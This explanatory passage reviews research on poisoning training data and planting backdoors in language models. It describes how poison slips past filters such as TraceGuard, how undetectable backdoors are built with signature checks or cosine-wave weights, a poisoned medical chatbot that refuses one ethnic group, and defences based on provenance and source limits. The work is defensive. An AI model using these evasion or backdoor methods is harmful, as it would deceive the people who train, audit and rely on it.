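*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested filters on a dataset of math questions and answers from many contributors. One contributor had added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 ordinary ones so that the finished model would reveal other people's questions. The filters were three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged each example. They were tested in ten settings, and in five of them they caught none of the poisoned examples.

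The best one reached an F1 score of 0.378. This score combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection / (precision + detection)

The filter had a precision of 0.369 and a detection rate of 0.388, so it would have left about 61 of the 100 poisoned examples in place. In one model, 50 had been enough to raise the leak to 3.7 times its normal rate. The test favoured the three programs, because the researchers set them to flag 2% of the examples, the true share of poison.

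This filter detected 39% of poisoned documents and wrongly flagged about 1.3% of clean ones. In a corpus of a billion documents with 250 poisoned ones, it would catch about 97 of the poisoned documents and wrongly flag about 13 million clean ones.

Other poisoned data is easy to catch. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) poisoned a dataset to protect it, so that any model trained on it would give a secret response to a secret prompt. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough. Neither the prompt nor the response appeared anywhere in the data, so a search for them would have found nothing, but a standard quality classifier from Nvidia rated every poisoned text as low quality. The texts look like strings of unrelated words to a person. The researchers hadn't tried to disguise them, and they didn't report how much clean text the classifier would have thrown out.

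The 250-document experiment, which produced the most alarming number in this research, used gibberish that ordinary cleaning would probably remove too. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner training text. When Graf and colleagues tested this, the rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept about two thirds of the planted false claims. The documents that Hu and colleagues planted are harder to filter out. Those written as ordinary prose worked better than those that imitated a chat, whose format a filter might have recognized. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) describes even better disguised poison, which resembled ordinary safety training and made a medical chatbot refuse questions from one ethnic group.

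Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *TraceGuard*, they argue that an attacker can make each example look normal, but a small group of examples changes a model only if they all push it the same way. The examples must therefore share something a filter can look for, such as a phrase or a wrong association. TraceGuard measures six signs of this in collections of captioned images. For one sign, it finds the ten images most similar to a given image and checks whether their captions resemble that image's caption. For another, it counts how often a phrase recurs. It then removes examples that rank high on several signs at once.

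Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23% of the clean data. The researchers also tested an attacker who knew the method and disguised both images and captions. In one such test, the detection rate fell to 1%, but the attack's success rate before any filtering also fell, as expected, from 87.4% to 8.1%.

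Other results are less favorable to TraceGuard. A different attack varied its wording to adapt, which cut detection to 12.7%, and the attack succeeded 16.5% of the time. In a third case, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, but the attack still worked 94% of the time. TraceGuard also deleted 5% to 10% of collections that contained no poison, and 20% of a mixed collection.

For language models, the most serious limitation is the poisoning rate. In the attack where Li and colleagues varied this rate, TraceGuard missed the poison at every rate they tried below 5%. A rate of 5% is thousands of times the share that Souly and colleagues needed. The argument that effective poison leaves a trace may be right, but 250 documents that share a phrase don't stand out in a web corpus, where licence notices, song lyrics and advertising slogans recur that often.

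### Comparing data with a trusted set

Some defences treat data as suspicious if it differs from a small set of examples that somebody has verified as clean, so they depend heavily on that set being clean. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Zeng and colleagues in which five such defences failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. One detector did worse than guessing with a single poisoned image among 100. Careful inspection doesn't reliably keep poisoned images out of the trusted set. 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had slight alterations and correct labels.

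The risk of poison in the trusted set depends on how common it is in the data the developer samples. If 2% of a fine-tuning dataset is poisoned, the chance that 100 random examples are all clean is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. In a corpus with 250 poisoned documents per billion, that chance is above 99.99%. A trusted set for pretraining would therefore almost certainly be clean, but it would be far too small to represent the web, so a filter would treat many rare but legitimate documents as suspicious.

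Han and colleagues suggest keeping verified poison in the set as well. Their method scores each new example by its similarity to the verified ones:

score = Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, and the weight wⱼ grows with similarity. If a new image has weight 4 for a known poison and weight 1 for each of two clean images, its score is 4/6, or 0.67. On a standard set of small photographs, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every attack that used no trigger, and discarded less than 2% of the data. Someone must find the first few poisoned examples by other means, so the method is more useful for investigating an attack afterward than for routine screening.

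### Backdoors in weights that no test can find

If poison can't be filtered out of the data, a developer may not be able to find its effects in the finished model either. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a company hired to train a model, such as one that decides on loans, can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will reveal. The proof depends on certain cryptographic assumptions.

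Their most general construction works with any model. The company adds a small program that treats part of each input as a digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the program returns whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise, it returns the model's normal answer. An ordinary input has practically no chance of containing a valid signature. Someone who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the company's answer, so no benchmark would help, however large. A person who reads the model's code might notice the signature check.

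Another construction hides the backdoor even from people who can see all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple models. One of these computes many cosine waves in random directions and trains only the weights that combine them. The company draws the directions from a distribution that looks random but follows a secret pattern. Adding a secret vector to an input then shifts every wave by about half a period, and because

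cos(2π(a + ½)) = −cos(2πa)

this reverses each term and with it the model's answer. Telling these directions from honest ones would mean solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

Unlike with signed manifests, a break in the cryptography would help the defender here. The unnamed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 might make a backdoor detectable if it relies on an affected signature scheme. But an attacker could use a signature scheme from NIST's post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. Two of those standards are also based on variants of learning with errors, and cryptographers have proved that the continuous version is hard if the ordinary version is. The announcement therefore gives no reason to think that either construction has failed.

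Later researchers have extended the result and found ways around it. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) shows how to hide backdoors from people who have the full model by using program obfuscation, which scrambles code so that nobody can understand it. The proof needs a form of obfuscation that is far too slow for large models today.

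Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that one can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and the model has a backdoor at 5. To get the answer for 5, the user picks a random number such as 20, enters 25 and 20, and subtracts the second result from the first: 75 − 60 = 15. The model never receives the input that would trigger the backdoor. This method requires a task with a known mathematical structure, and writing text has none that would work.

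The attacker in these proofs also has much more power than someone who posts poisoned documents on the web, because the company chooses the code and the random numbers. Nobody has shown that poisoned text alone can give a language model a backdoor with this kind of guarantee. The theorems matter most to people who download or buy finished weights, who have to decide whether to trust the supplier because testing can't rule out such a backdoor. Developers who train their own models can draw the random numbers from a public source and make the run repeatable, which keeps a dishonest trainer from choosing patterned ones.

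### Where provenance can replace content checks

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who controlled it. It allows rules that don't depend on recognizing poison, such as a limit on how much any one source may contribute. With a limit of 10 documents per source, an attacker who needs 250 documents needs 25 sources. Anthropic considers access to training data, rather than the exact number of documents, the main obstacle for attackers, so these limits are a sensible place to start.

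A limit helps more when new identities are harder to obtain. It would work well for crowdsourced fine-tuning if contributors have to prove who they are. It does little against someone who can register 25 web domains, and it fails against planted comments because each one is attributed to an honest website. To address comments, the developer would have to record which parts of a page came from the site's owner and which from visitors. Dropping visitors' text during extraction would block planted comments, but it would also remove many useful discussions.

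Provenance works best for data written by other models. A developer can't tell from a list of numbers that the model that wrote it was instructed to speak German, but can see this in a record of the model, its fine-tuning and its instructions. Since subliminal learning mostly requires the teacher and student to share a base model, the developer can also use the record to identify which datasets carry that risk for which student. The record has to come from whoever ran the teacher, so it offers no protection if that person is the attacker.

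Developers can also combine source limits with redundancy. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) splits a training set into many parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A poisoned example can corrupt only the one model that trains on it. If 70 of 100 models vote for one answer and 30 for another, an attacker has to corrupt at least 20 models to change the outcome. By extension, if a developer puts everything from one source into the same part, the guarantee applies to a number of corrupt sources instead of a number of corrupt documents. This is the closest equivalent of a majority vote among copies of a file, and it works for small classifiers. It is impractical for a large language model because each of the hundred models would train on only a hundredth of the text.

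Training only on trusted sources would exclude most strangers' text, but it would make the corpus much smaller, and trusted sources can be tampered with too. According to Souly and colleagues, earlier work estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Using trusted data only for post-training isn't enough either, because the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted survived post-training on trusted data.

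Provenance can't establish whether a text is true, because an honest publisher can be wrong and an attacker can take over a respected account. Where errors are dangerous, as in medicine, somebody still has to compare the content with an independent source. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs and limiting what the agent may do. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue the harmful command, so a check at that point can stop it even if nobody has found the poisoned data.
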